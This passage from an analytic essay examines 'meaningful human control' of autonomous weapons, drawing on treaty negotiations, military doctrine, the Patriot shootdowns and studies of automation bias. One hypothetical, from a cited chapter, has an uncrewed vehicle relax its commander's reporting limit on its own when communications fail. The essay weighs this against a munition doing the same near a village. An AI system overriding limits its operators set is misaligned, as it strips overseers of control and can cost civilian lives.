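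The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic had already shown how much depends on the wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the department asked for "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models". The company was willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapon systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical for national defence but said current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The department is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the refusal.

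Amodei's stated objection was to the technology's reliability, the first of Moyes's four elements, not to its operators' judgment. A contract that only required the department to follow Directive 3000.09 would not have resolved that objection. The directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. In the American view, a commander who decides when and where to release such a weapon may already have exercised enough judgment.

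Even a contract that excluded "fully autonomous weapons" would need to define them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a critical gap here because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, prevent the use of, disable, or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. Introducing Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of what this means for AI governance, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. An engineer at the company may understand the model's weaknesses better than anyone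 in that chain, but would have no power to withdraw it.

### Command instead of control

Military doctrine separates command from control. In Australian doctrine, command means having responsibility, authority and accountability, making decisions, and leading. Control is the narrower authority over part of what subordinates do, so that they carry out their orders. An Australian officer may therefore read "meaningful human control" as requiring the lesser of the two.

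Adam Hepworth and three colleagues quote this doctrine in *Meaningful human command*, an April 2026 chapter with the same main title as S. Kate Devitt's 2023 chapter. They want to extend "mission command" to machines. Under this philosophy, a commander explains an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve the purpose. It goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it. A lieutenant who changes the route without asking is still under the colonel's command. Hepworth and his colleagues think a machine could have similar freedom.

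They define meaningful human control as direct supervision of a system by an operator who can intervene. Defined this way, it conflicts with autonomy, and they find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then hold them back to satisfy it. They also argue that an enemy can jam the link that constant supervision depends on, and that waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed.

These arguments are strong against ICRAC's conditions. They are much weaker against the Delft account, which does not require supervision during an attack, and against the ICRC's limits on area and duration, which a commander sets before launch. A weapon can stay within such limits without a radio link. So part of the conflict between control and autonomy comes from defining control narrowly.

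The chapter illustrates its proposal with a fictional rescue. A soldier needs surgery, and aircraft cannot reach the unit. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in ordinary language, to take the soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's report does not get through at first, so the vehicle relaxes the limit and continues. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

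The vehicle's detour is easy to accept because it takes a few minutes and may save a life. Suppose instead that a loitering munition is sent to destroy a rocket launcher within an assigned area, and the launcher drives out of the area just as the radio fails. If the munition relaxed its limits to serve the commander's broader purpose, it could strike in a village nobody had assessed. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot stay within the intended limits to break off or request operator input. That seems the better rule for weapons, even though some launchers will get away.

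### Can anyone command a machine?

A subordinate has to understand an order. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. He answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for two of them. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust is impossible because the machine cannot trust the commander, but they think the commander's confidence in the machine may be enough.

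They base the changes on recent advances in AI, a review of the literature and the story of the rescue. The story is weak evidence, since the vehicle understands its orders only because the plot requires it to. They also admit that, in research on shared understanding between people and machines, the machine's side is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". AI has improved greatly since 2020, and a current system may well interpret orders correctly nearly every time. But in the hard cases an order's purpose conflicts with its limits, and a commander needs to know beforehand how the machine will resolve that conflict.

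Responsibility is a bigger problem. A lieutenant must refuse unlawful orders, and a court can punish a lieutenant who commits a crime, so mission command passes on responsibility along with discretion. A commander can give a machine discretion but not responsibility, and therefore has to keep more of the responsibility. The existing law of command responsibility does not quite cover this either, because it makes commanders liable for culpably failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a machine doesn't commit crimes.

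Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon. They would hold the military unit accountable as a whole, with its shared norms and controls. Such a chain always exists, but everyone in it may have acted reasonably on what they knew, as in Crootof's case of the well-tested weapon that does something unforeseen.

A dog handler may be a better model than a colonel for human control of weapons. A dog understands some of its handler's orders, but if it bites a child, people ask whether the handler trained it properly, knew its temperament and should have let it off the lead there. These questions concern predictability and limits on use. An army that answered them for its weapons would have much of what the ICRC means by human control.

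The proposal also leans towards the control reading because Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful" to be "outcomes-based rather than actions-based", so command is meaningful if the machine achieves what the commander intended within the set bounds. They say less about how carefully the commander must think before forming the intention. Their first design requirement is more autonomy, since a simple robot cannot interpret a commander's intent. This is a reasonable way to organise work with machines that an army has already decided to trust, but it gives little help in deciding which weapons to trust.

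### Orders written in advance

Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) starts from a different problem, which is that people and machines often work at different speeds. A cyber defence system may act before anyone can read the alert. An undersea drone may spend weeks crossing empty ocean while the person watching it loses concentration. In a swarm, too much happens at once for a person to follow. In each case, the person formally in charge may contribute almost nothing at the moment of action.

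Devitt's solution is the advance control directive, modeled on the advance care directive in medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used such directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. An advance control directive would similarly let a competent person decide in advance what a machine should do during periods when no human can intervene.

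Preparing one takes a team. The commander works with lawyers, technologists, simulation experts and operational staff, and they rehearse the mission at a speed people can follow. They slow the cyber defence down until they can examine each decision, and they speed the undersea voyage up so that the decisions come close together. Then they write down, among other things:

- what the system can do, and in what terrain and weather they can rely on it;
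- which missions it may carry out, and under what legal obligations;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which behaviour the commander has authorised;
- what records the system must keep for a later review.

Devitt suggests that a more senior commander should also understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. She argues only that an autonomous weapon ought to have such a directive if it is acceptable, not that any particular weapon is acceptable.

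This is almost the opposite of the 2026 proposal, despite the shared name. Hepworth and colleagues want the commander to avoid detailed instructions and let the machine use its initiative. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many options and an authorised path for each. She sees an advantage in the machine being unable to reconsider the agreement.

Of all the proposals to replace "control", Devitt's comes closest to the joint reading because it places demands on both the human and the machine. A medical directive loses its validity if the patient agreed to it on misleading or insufficient information, and Devitt applies the same test to commanders. A commander who saw only part of the evidence could not bear moral responsibility for what followed. The machine must keep to the authorised paths, which connect what it does to what the commander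 decided.

Devitt herself reports the most worrying evidence against the idea. Studies of advance care directives have largely failed to link them to the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients can't foresee the choices that will arise. The problem is presumably worse in war, where the enemy is trying to outwit the other side. Devitt mentions a sensor that reports a truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. She answers that people can limit a machine to the functions they can plan for. This should work fairly well for a torpedo sent against a particular ship, but much less well for a weapon that has to tell fighters from farmers.

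The analogy also fails on consent. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body. Devitt considers the objection that commanders don't put themselves at risk in this way, and replies that they do risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or allowed something wrong. But the people in the weapon's path have not consented, so an advance control directive lacks the authority that consent gives a patient's directive. It can still show that a commander planned with care, which would be useful to an investigator.

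### Control spread across many people

Ekelhof criticises participants in the debate for imagining one human and one weapon. Her *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) instead examines how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. NATO divides this work into six phases: setting the commander's objectives, developing targets, analysing which capabilities suit them, deciding on and assigning forces, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Different people make important decisions in each phase.

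In a planned air strike with a satellite-guided bomb, analysts identify a building as an enemy headquarters. Specialists estimate how many civilians the blast might harm and choose a bomb and fuse to reduce that number. A lawyer advises, and a commander approves the strike. The pilot then flies above the clouds, releases the bomb at the right point and may never see the building.

If meaningful human control requires the pilot to know what is in the building and weigh the harm personally, or the commander to release the bomb, this ordinary strike lacks it. Yet people made every important choice, and most of them had far more time than a pilot with seconds to decide. Someone who looked only at the cockpit would find very little control and might wrongly conclude there was none.

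The same mistake can happen in reverse when an army keeps a person in the cockpit, or at the launch button, but automates the earlier phases in which people used to choose the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If that exclusion covers targeting software, the requirement of human judgment applies only to the drone that delivers the explosive, after a program has made the main choice. Ekelhof's approach would direct attention to the earlier phases.

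Spreading decisions over several people can make an attack safer, but only if they check independently. Suppose three people review a target and each would catch 80 per cent of mistakes. If they work independently, together they miss 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third simply sign because they assume the first did the job properly, the three miss 20 per cent, even though the organisation chart is the same.

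It may also look the same when something goes wrong and nobody accepts the blame. The analysts relied on the sensor, the commander on the analysts, and the pilot on the commander. An army can reduce this problem by recording who was responsible for each decision, such as verifying the target, estimating civilian harm or cancelling the strike. Devitt's directive would include such a record for the machine's functions. The tracing condition is harder to meet. It requires a person who both understands what the system may do and accepts responsibility for it, and a process with many specialists can easily run without one.

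Ekelhof's argument is mainly about where control lies, and it doesn't settle how much is enough. An army could describe its six phases accurately and still carry out each of them badly. The argument also leaves open whether "meaningful" describes the control or the human, because every phase now raises the questions of what the people there know and what they can change.

They also come up between phases. Suppose that an hour before the air strike, an analyst learns that a family has moved into the building. The analyst has the knowledge, the commander has the authority to cancel, and the pilot can still hold off dropping the bomb. If the analyst's message takes 70 minutes to reach the commander, it will arrive after the strike has killed the family, even though all three may have done their jobs properly.

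## When control must be exercised, and over what

In the air strike on the headquarters, the commander could have called off the bomb until shortly before it fell, but was relying on information about the building that was at least an hour old. Supporters of human control disagree about how old such information may be when the weapon strikes, and about what the person should control.

### Control over what?

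Roff and Moyes begin their list of unsettled issues with "Meaningful human control over what?" People might control the weapon, a single attack, an operation of many attacks, or the effects on nearby people and objects. Someone can have one kind of control without another. A drone crew can fly the drone perfectly but have little control over the effects because they don't know that children are sleeping in the shed they are about to hit. An admiral can start, stop and confine an operation without knowing about any particular attack in it.

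Roff and Moyes argue that humans must control each individual attack. The legal duty to take precautions falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, so Roff and Moyes infer that there must be human control at the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement. This is the tactical level, where units fight. Armies distinguish it from the operational level, where leaders plan campaigns, and the strategic level, where they set the war's aims. A general who orders weapons to destroy enemy armour throughout a province does not, by giving that order, control each attack the weapons make. On this view, a weapon also may not move on from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

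This rule only works if people can count attacks, and Roff and Moyes regard how close together the targets of one attack must be, and how long an attack may last, as open questions. Suppose a commander launches a group of munitions at dusk to destroy any air-defence radars they find along 300 kilometres of coast, and they hit twelve by dawn. A single judgement at dusk may be enough if that is one attack, but if it is twelve, each needs its own. The ICRC would count twelve but let a commander assess them together at activation, although it would probably reject so large an area and so long a time. So even if states agreed on how to count attacks, they could still disagree about when somebody has to assess each one.

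The ICRC's focus on effects makes the counting less important. Effects are what matter to the people nearby, but effects come last, so humans can control them only through earlier actions.

### From design to abort

People can shape a strike at several points.

| Moment | What people can still decide | What they cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What the weapon treats as a target, and whether silence counts as approval | Where and against whom an army will use it |
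| Testing | Whether to accept the weapon, and for which surroundings | How an enemy will try to deceive it |
| Setting mission limits | Area, duration, types of target, number of strikes | What will move into the area |
| Activation | Whether to launch now | What will change before the strike |
| Engagement | Whether to strike this object | What the sensors do not show |
| Abort | Whether to call off a strike that has begun | What a longer look would show |

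People generally know more about the strike at the later moments but can change less. An engineer can redesign the whole weapon but knows nothing about the village where it will be used, while an operator with an abort button may be looking at the village but can only call off the strike.

Governments argued about these moments when they negotiated the definition of a LAWS. The draft excluded systems whose users had determined the specific target. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair proposed on 31 August that the exclusion should also require users to determine "the moment of engagement". Israel objected the next day that a human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. China pointed out that operators of passively triggered weapons, which armies have had since the First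 World War, can't determine the exact moment either. Several delegations preferred "circumstances" to "moment". Singapore replied that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, only anticipate them. Brazil did not want the definition to exclude a weapon just because someone had named a target, when the operators might know nothing about the conditions in which it would strike.

Brazil's worry seems justified. Norway gave the example of a vehicle with a particular licence plate. A commander may be certain which lorry to destroy, but the lorry could be on an empty road at noon and parked outside a school at 12.40. The expected harm to civilians would be greater outside the school, even though the human had chosen the same target.

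### Direct and indirect control

At the GGE's online consultation on 28 May 2025, the chair asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly beforehand. Varella reports that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before selection and engagement. France emphasised the programming of the weapon and the framework for its use, including rules of engagement and a mission limited in time and space. But it also wanted operators to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability and, in some situations, to deactivate it where feasible.

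Austria thought control was needed in both development and engagement. It added that indirect control differs from direct control in quality and does not necessarily come earlier. This distinction is useful because an officer who narrows the search area during a flight is acting late but still indirectly.

Human Rights Watch (2025) found the chair's questions about direct and indirect control hard to answer because nobody had defined either term. The chair's background paper seemed to treat a kill switch as direct control and preset parameters as indirect control. Human Rights Watch answered that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and that the value of the parameters depends on how far ahead people set them. It said that for control to be meaningful, people should exercise it "at the time of attack, not long before", because the person using the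 weapon has to judge proportionality in surroundings that change quickly.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Human Rights Watch agreed that absolute control is not required, and France wanted a means of deactivation in some cases. Much of the disagreement is about how much time "long before" means, and Human Rights Watch did not give a figure.

Delegates also used "control" and "judgement" to refer to different stages. For South Africa, control meant operating the weapon and overseeing it throughout the targeting process, while judgement meant the higher-level decision about when and how to employ it. Australia agreed about judgement but located control in design, testing and the setting of parameters. If a treaty required "human judgement and control" without further detail, South Africa could read it as requiring continued oversight of the weapon after launch, while Australia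 could think it had met the requirement before launch.

### Software as an earlier decision

If people can exercise control before launch, they might also exercise it when they write the software. Tim McFarland argues this in a personal 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. People write the instructions that determine when a weapon attacks, so it follows a decision process that people defined, even if a soldier would decide differently. McFarland thinks this also holds for software that learns, because people define how it learns. An army choosing between an autonomous weapon and a manual one is therefore choosing between a process someone defined earlier and a decision someone makes at the time. He concludes that "autonomous control is human control", whether or not anyone can intervene.

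The United States delegate similarly said at the September 2026 session that weapons have had automated controls for decades, and that these controls have given effect to human judgements about what the law requires.

McFarland is right that the weapon does not take a decision away from people the way a mutinous soldier would. But if all software counts as human control, every autonomous weapon is under human control, which is why Article 36 wanted to qualify "control" with an adjective. McFarland does not claim that software is always enough. When a reader asked what was "meaningful" about this kind of control, he answered that one has to assess the combined effect of the software, the operator's live inputs and any other measures. He also accepts that the operator's decision may become broader and more like a policy.

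The main objection is that a proportionality judgement depends on facts that nobody has when the programmer writes the code. A programmer could tell a weapon not to strike a bridge with more than five people on it, and its sensors could count the people. But whether the harm is excessive also depends on the military advantage of destroying it, which may be large at dawn and almost nothing at noon, after the enemy column has crossed. The programmer cannot know about the column years in advance. The commander could enter the bridge's value at launch, but that value can go out of date during the flight. So McFarland's argument shows that the decision comes from people, but not that they knew enough to make it.

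His own standard allows for this. He would have armies use autonomous systems only as far as they can show that the systems meet every legal and ethical constraint, and he accepts that this may sometimes require much direct human involvement. Compliance is harder to show when a system can learn. Another reader doubted that programmers could control what a weapon would later learn. McFarland replied that developers must restrict what it can learn and verify the result, but he left open whether they must foresee each change in behaviour and whether a significant new behaviour requires a new legal review.

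### The whole life cycle

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco argues for looking at control at more than one moment. In her scenario, an armed drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and asks for permission to strike. The drone fires with one second left, while the operator is still deliberating, and six noncombatants die. Public discussion then focuses on whether the operator had meaningful human control. Trabucco would also ask about the designers and the planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas.

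The distances support her. If the vehicle was travelling at 40 km/h, it was about 170 metres from the residential area when the alert came and about 11 metres away when the drone fired. A planner could have prevented this strike by forbidding any within 500 metres of housing, and a designer could have prevented it by making the drone fire only if the operator approved. Both had far more time to decide than the operator's 15 seconds.

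Trabucco calls meaningful human control "a moving target". She denies that it lies mainly at one stage, and also that all the stages together constitute it. On her view, a reviewer can look more widely for people who could have prevented a bad strike, but has no way to tell when their combined efforts are enough. Roff and Moyes also divide control into layers, before, during and after the use of force, but they distinguish the layers by function. In their account, good design and accountability support human judgement about each attack but cannot replace it.

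In September 2026 the GGE's chair proposed allowing indirect control only if people had determined that the use of the weapon would comply with the law. This condition would have kept early control from being used as an excuse. The United States objected that existing law does not require such a specific determination and that making one is not always practically possible. But if nobody can tell whether a planned use will be lawful, there is also reason to doubt that the people who set it up control it.

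Early control also requires testers to know what they are testing. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that the 2026 definition may cover sensors that are not weapons, just because they can feed data to one. States might then have to review those sensors too. In a network whose parts change roles, the combination that carries out a strike may be one that nobody has tested.

### Forty minutes later

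Suppose a commander checks that a circular search area with a radius of 2 kilometres contains no civilians, then approves it. A munition strikes there 40 minutes later. In that time, a vehicle moving at 40 km/h can travel about 27 kilometres (40 × 40/60), so a bus that was far outside the area during the check may be in the middle of it when the munition strikes.

In general, a vehicle can be inside the area at the time of the strike if, at the time of approval, it was within

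*R* + *vt*

of the centre, where *R* is the radius of the area, *v* the vehicle's speed and *t* the delay. Here that is 2 + 26.7, or 28.7 kilometres. The commander checked about 13 square kilometres, but to rule out every such vehicle would have had to check about 2,600. This is a worst case, since roads bend and most drivers are going somewhere else. But a commander who knows nothing about the traffic cannot assume much better.

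If the munition strikes within 5 minutes, the distance falls to 5.3 kilometres and the area to about 90 square kilometres. The commander can also use the formula to set a time limit. If the commander has good surveillance out to 10 kilometres from the centre, the approval remains valid for (10 − 2)/40 of an hour, or 12 minutes. If vehicles move at 80 km/h rather than 40, it remains valid for 6 minutes.

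Halving the munition's search radius to 1 kilometre hardly helps with old information, because vehicles could still come from anywhere in about 2,400 square kilometres. But it cuts the search area to a quarter, so that area should contain about a quarter as many vehicles at any moment.

Limiting a munition to one type of target, such as tanks, rules out attacks on a bus if its sensors can reliably tell the two apart. This also deals with changes in legal status. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon limited to objects that are military by nature would not have targeted the bus at any point. An earlier rolling text contained this limit, but the 2026 draft report dropped it, and the ICRC asked states to put it back.

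These limits leave some of the problem unsolved. A radar station does not move, but a family walking at 5 km/h covers 3.3 kilometres in 40 minutes and could reach the station from outside the search area. The weapon would then hit a lawful target but might still cause excessive harm. A tank crew could also surrender in that time.

The first strike also changes the scene. Neighbours and medics may run towards the wreck, so the commander's assessment is less reliable for a second strike, even a minute later. This is a good reason to limit the number of engagements, which was among the limits listed in the GGE on LAWS's rolling text of December 2025. In September 2026 the chair proposed deleting that item, partly because the text already limited the scale of an operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey agreed, saying that nobody can usefully fix the number in advance when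 several platforms operate together. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots replied that a system capable of unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable.

Limits also have to stay in force. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted states to keep the assurance that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters. Turkey wanted more flexible wording, so that a system could still defend itself and complete its mission when an enemy jams its communications. In the example, if a munition gave itself another 20 minutes, a vehicle could have travelled 13 kilometres further. Armies may also abandon the limits. Human Rights Watch recalled that supporters of cluster munitions used to say armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but that states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns.

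In theory, a working abort link helps more than any of these limits. If an operator can call off the strike until ten seconds before impact, the time between the last human judgement and impact falls from 40 minutes to ten seconds, in which a vehicle at 40 km/h covers only about 110 metres. But this assumes that the operator is watching, has a clear picture and can decide before that cutoff.

### What would settle the matter?

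On the control reading, the timing of control does not matter in itself. Control at the design stage or before launch is enough if the weapon's effects stay within what people decided. This reading fits the German and Australian position, but it would count against a weapon whose limits still allow 40 minutes of unpredictable traffic.

The human reading makes it harder to say when control must be exercised. A person needs current facts, which favours deciding close to the strike, but also time to think, which favours deciding earlier. Human Rights Watch emphasises the facts, while Devitt's advance control directives give people time to think. The joint reading suggests choosing the latest moment at which someone can still think properly and control the weapon. That may be before launch at sea, but a minute before the strike on a busy road. If nobody can think properly in that minute, the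 army should not use the weapon there.

Armies could test much of this in exercises. One team would approve strikes when the weapon was activated, and a second team, with current information and plenty of time to study it, would record whether it still approved each strike at the moment of impact. Repeating this with different delays and surroundings would show how quickly approvals stop being valid. If the second team withdrew one approval in 10,000 after 40 minutes at sea, there would be little reason to demand later control there. A withdrawal rate of one in 20 after five minutes on a road would make preset limits of that length indefensible there without a usable way to abort.

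The exercise would also have to measure how often people make mistakes when they decide at the last moment. Shorter delays mean fewer errors from outdated information but probably more from haste, and the best moment to decide is when the two kinds of error together cause the least harm. The results would not answer the argument from dignity, which does not depend on how many errors people make.

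## How people perform when they supervise automated systems

An abort link that works until ten seconds before impact can save people only if the operator uses it. The control reading and the human reading differ on whether a working veto that nobody uses counts as meaningful control, but this difference matters much less in practice if people usually overrule the machine when it is wrong.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer has to approve each strike. A reviewer who catches 5 per cent of the errors approves strikes on 95 wrong targets. Wrong targets then make up 9.5 per cent of the strikes (95 of 995), compared with 10 per cent without a reviewer. A second reviewer with the same job description, screen and veto who catches 80 per cent of the errors approves strikes on 20 wrong targets.

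These numbers are invented. Real evidence comes from accidents with actual weapons, which are too few to give reliable rates, and from experiments, which give rates but in which participants' mistakes kill no one.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented accidents are the 2003 Patriot shootdowns during the Iraq war. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist writing for CNAS (2017), described the automatic mode as a significant jump in capability.

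Ten years earlier, Hawley had reported on the shootdowns for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. The system had classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

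The software may have classified almost every aircraft correctly despite that error rate. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that the nine enemy missiles appeared among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Software that mistakes one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile is right about friendly aircraft 99.995 per cent of the time, but it will raise about two false alarms in 41,000 sorties. If it also detects all nine missiles, two of its 11 alarms are false. Operators who watch such a system all day have good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when an alarm prompts them to fire.

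Hawley traces the accidents to decisions made long before the war. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without properly checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training and procedures did not reflect this. Crews practised routine drills, and the army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Patriot's organisational culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. But he warns against blaming the operators too much, since in one sense they did what the army had trained them to do.

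Other investigations also found faults in the equipment. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) reports that a British board of inquiry found no single cause. The factors it listed included the failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" system and Patriot's wide criteria for classifying threats. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The Defense Science Board added that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other units that might have known what was in the sky.

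A more sceptical crew might still have shot down the Tornado, because it would have had little information with which to check the machine's classification. The Defense Science Board and Hawley both wanted operators to have more control over engagements. Hawley also wanted better-trained crews, and he did not consider uncritical agreement with the system's recommendations to be effective supervision.

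### From operator to supervisor

Patriot's crews gradually became supervisors as engineers added automation to cope with faster and more varied threats. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that this has happened across air defence. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems involved in disasters. The disasters were the Patriot cases and the losses of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

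Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and that their remaining role is "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have little to do for hours and then have seconds to judge whether a machine has misread a situation. Bode and Watts call such control "meaningless" because operators cannot deliberate as fast as the system acts, and because human control has come to mean less as machines have taken over more tasks.

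Bode and Watts would require anyone who supervises a targeting system to understand how it chooses targets and where it tends to fail, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to scrutinise the system's decisions instead of over-trusting it. They add that operators should be able to abort an attack. This is close to the joint reading, although Bode and Watts emphasise most how the operator and the machine interact when the weapon is in use.

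Bode and Watts's evidence is better at showing how supervision fails than how often it fails. A study of disasters leaves out the times an operator noticed a mistake and held fire, because those rarely make the news. They also argue that decades of using these systems have created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role is acceptable. This is plausible but hard to establish, since by their own account policymakers have not stated the norm.

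People also sometimes trust the machine too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down the Iran Air flight, its combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists call the tendency to reject good automated advice algorithm aversion. A reviewer who vetoes many strikes may be good at spotting errors or may distrust computers in general, so anyone measuring the human contribution has to count both the bad recommendations the reviewer accepts and the good ones the reviewer rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of how well people use AI, which have to measure both whether people catch its errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

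### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did this ten times, with 7 or 10 seconds for each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an identification that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

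In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

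But changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how much harm deferring does.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

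Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. The estimates adjust for this, but West Point also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because they say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the reported total of 1,592 is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The 702 participants had five easier rounds each, and 45 per cent of those rounds included AI advice, which gives about 1,580. If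 the count included nearly every round with AI advice, some of the "rejections" came from people who were right at first, got AI advice that agreed, and kept their answer.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw a rapid series of eight images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, and its advice was random.

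When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. Participants who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it. It made little difference online whether the robot looked human or was a machine that displayed text.

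Holbrook and colleagues' participants most likely gave way so much more often than the cadets because they had nothing to check. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. These participants could think for as long as they liked before answering, but the mark had gone. Their full authority over the missile and a vivid reminder that children might die could not make up for the missing information.

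Familiarity with an adviser does not remove its influence either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of them (48 per cent) changed their answer, and 28 of those 30 changed it again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The proportion who changed their answer after the first advice was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21).

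This suggests people defer to advisers generally, not just to machines. But no group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. The question is also a moral one without an agreed answer, so changing one's mind may be a sign of reflection.

All these tasks differ greatly from the work of a real targeting cell, where people work in teams, have other sources and answer for the result. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The experiments also miss cases where people fail to act when the system gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues, for example, could test whether people followed wrong advice, but not this kind of failure. If a targeting system doesn't detect a family in a building, its reviewer may have no reason to look for one.

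People do not necessarily supervise a machine better when it becomes more accurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported more automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers reduce the wrong targets in the list of 1,000 from 100 to 10, and the reviewer, who used to catch half the errors, now catches only 5 per cent. The number of wrong strikes falls from 50 to between 9 and 10, which someone who cares only about outcomes should welcome. Someone who wants a person to make the decision should not welcome the change, because the reviewer used to prevent 50 wrong strikes per list and now prevents an average of one for every two lists.

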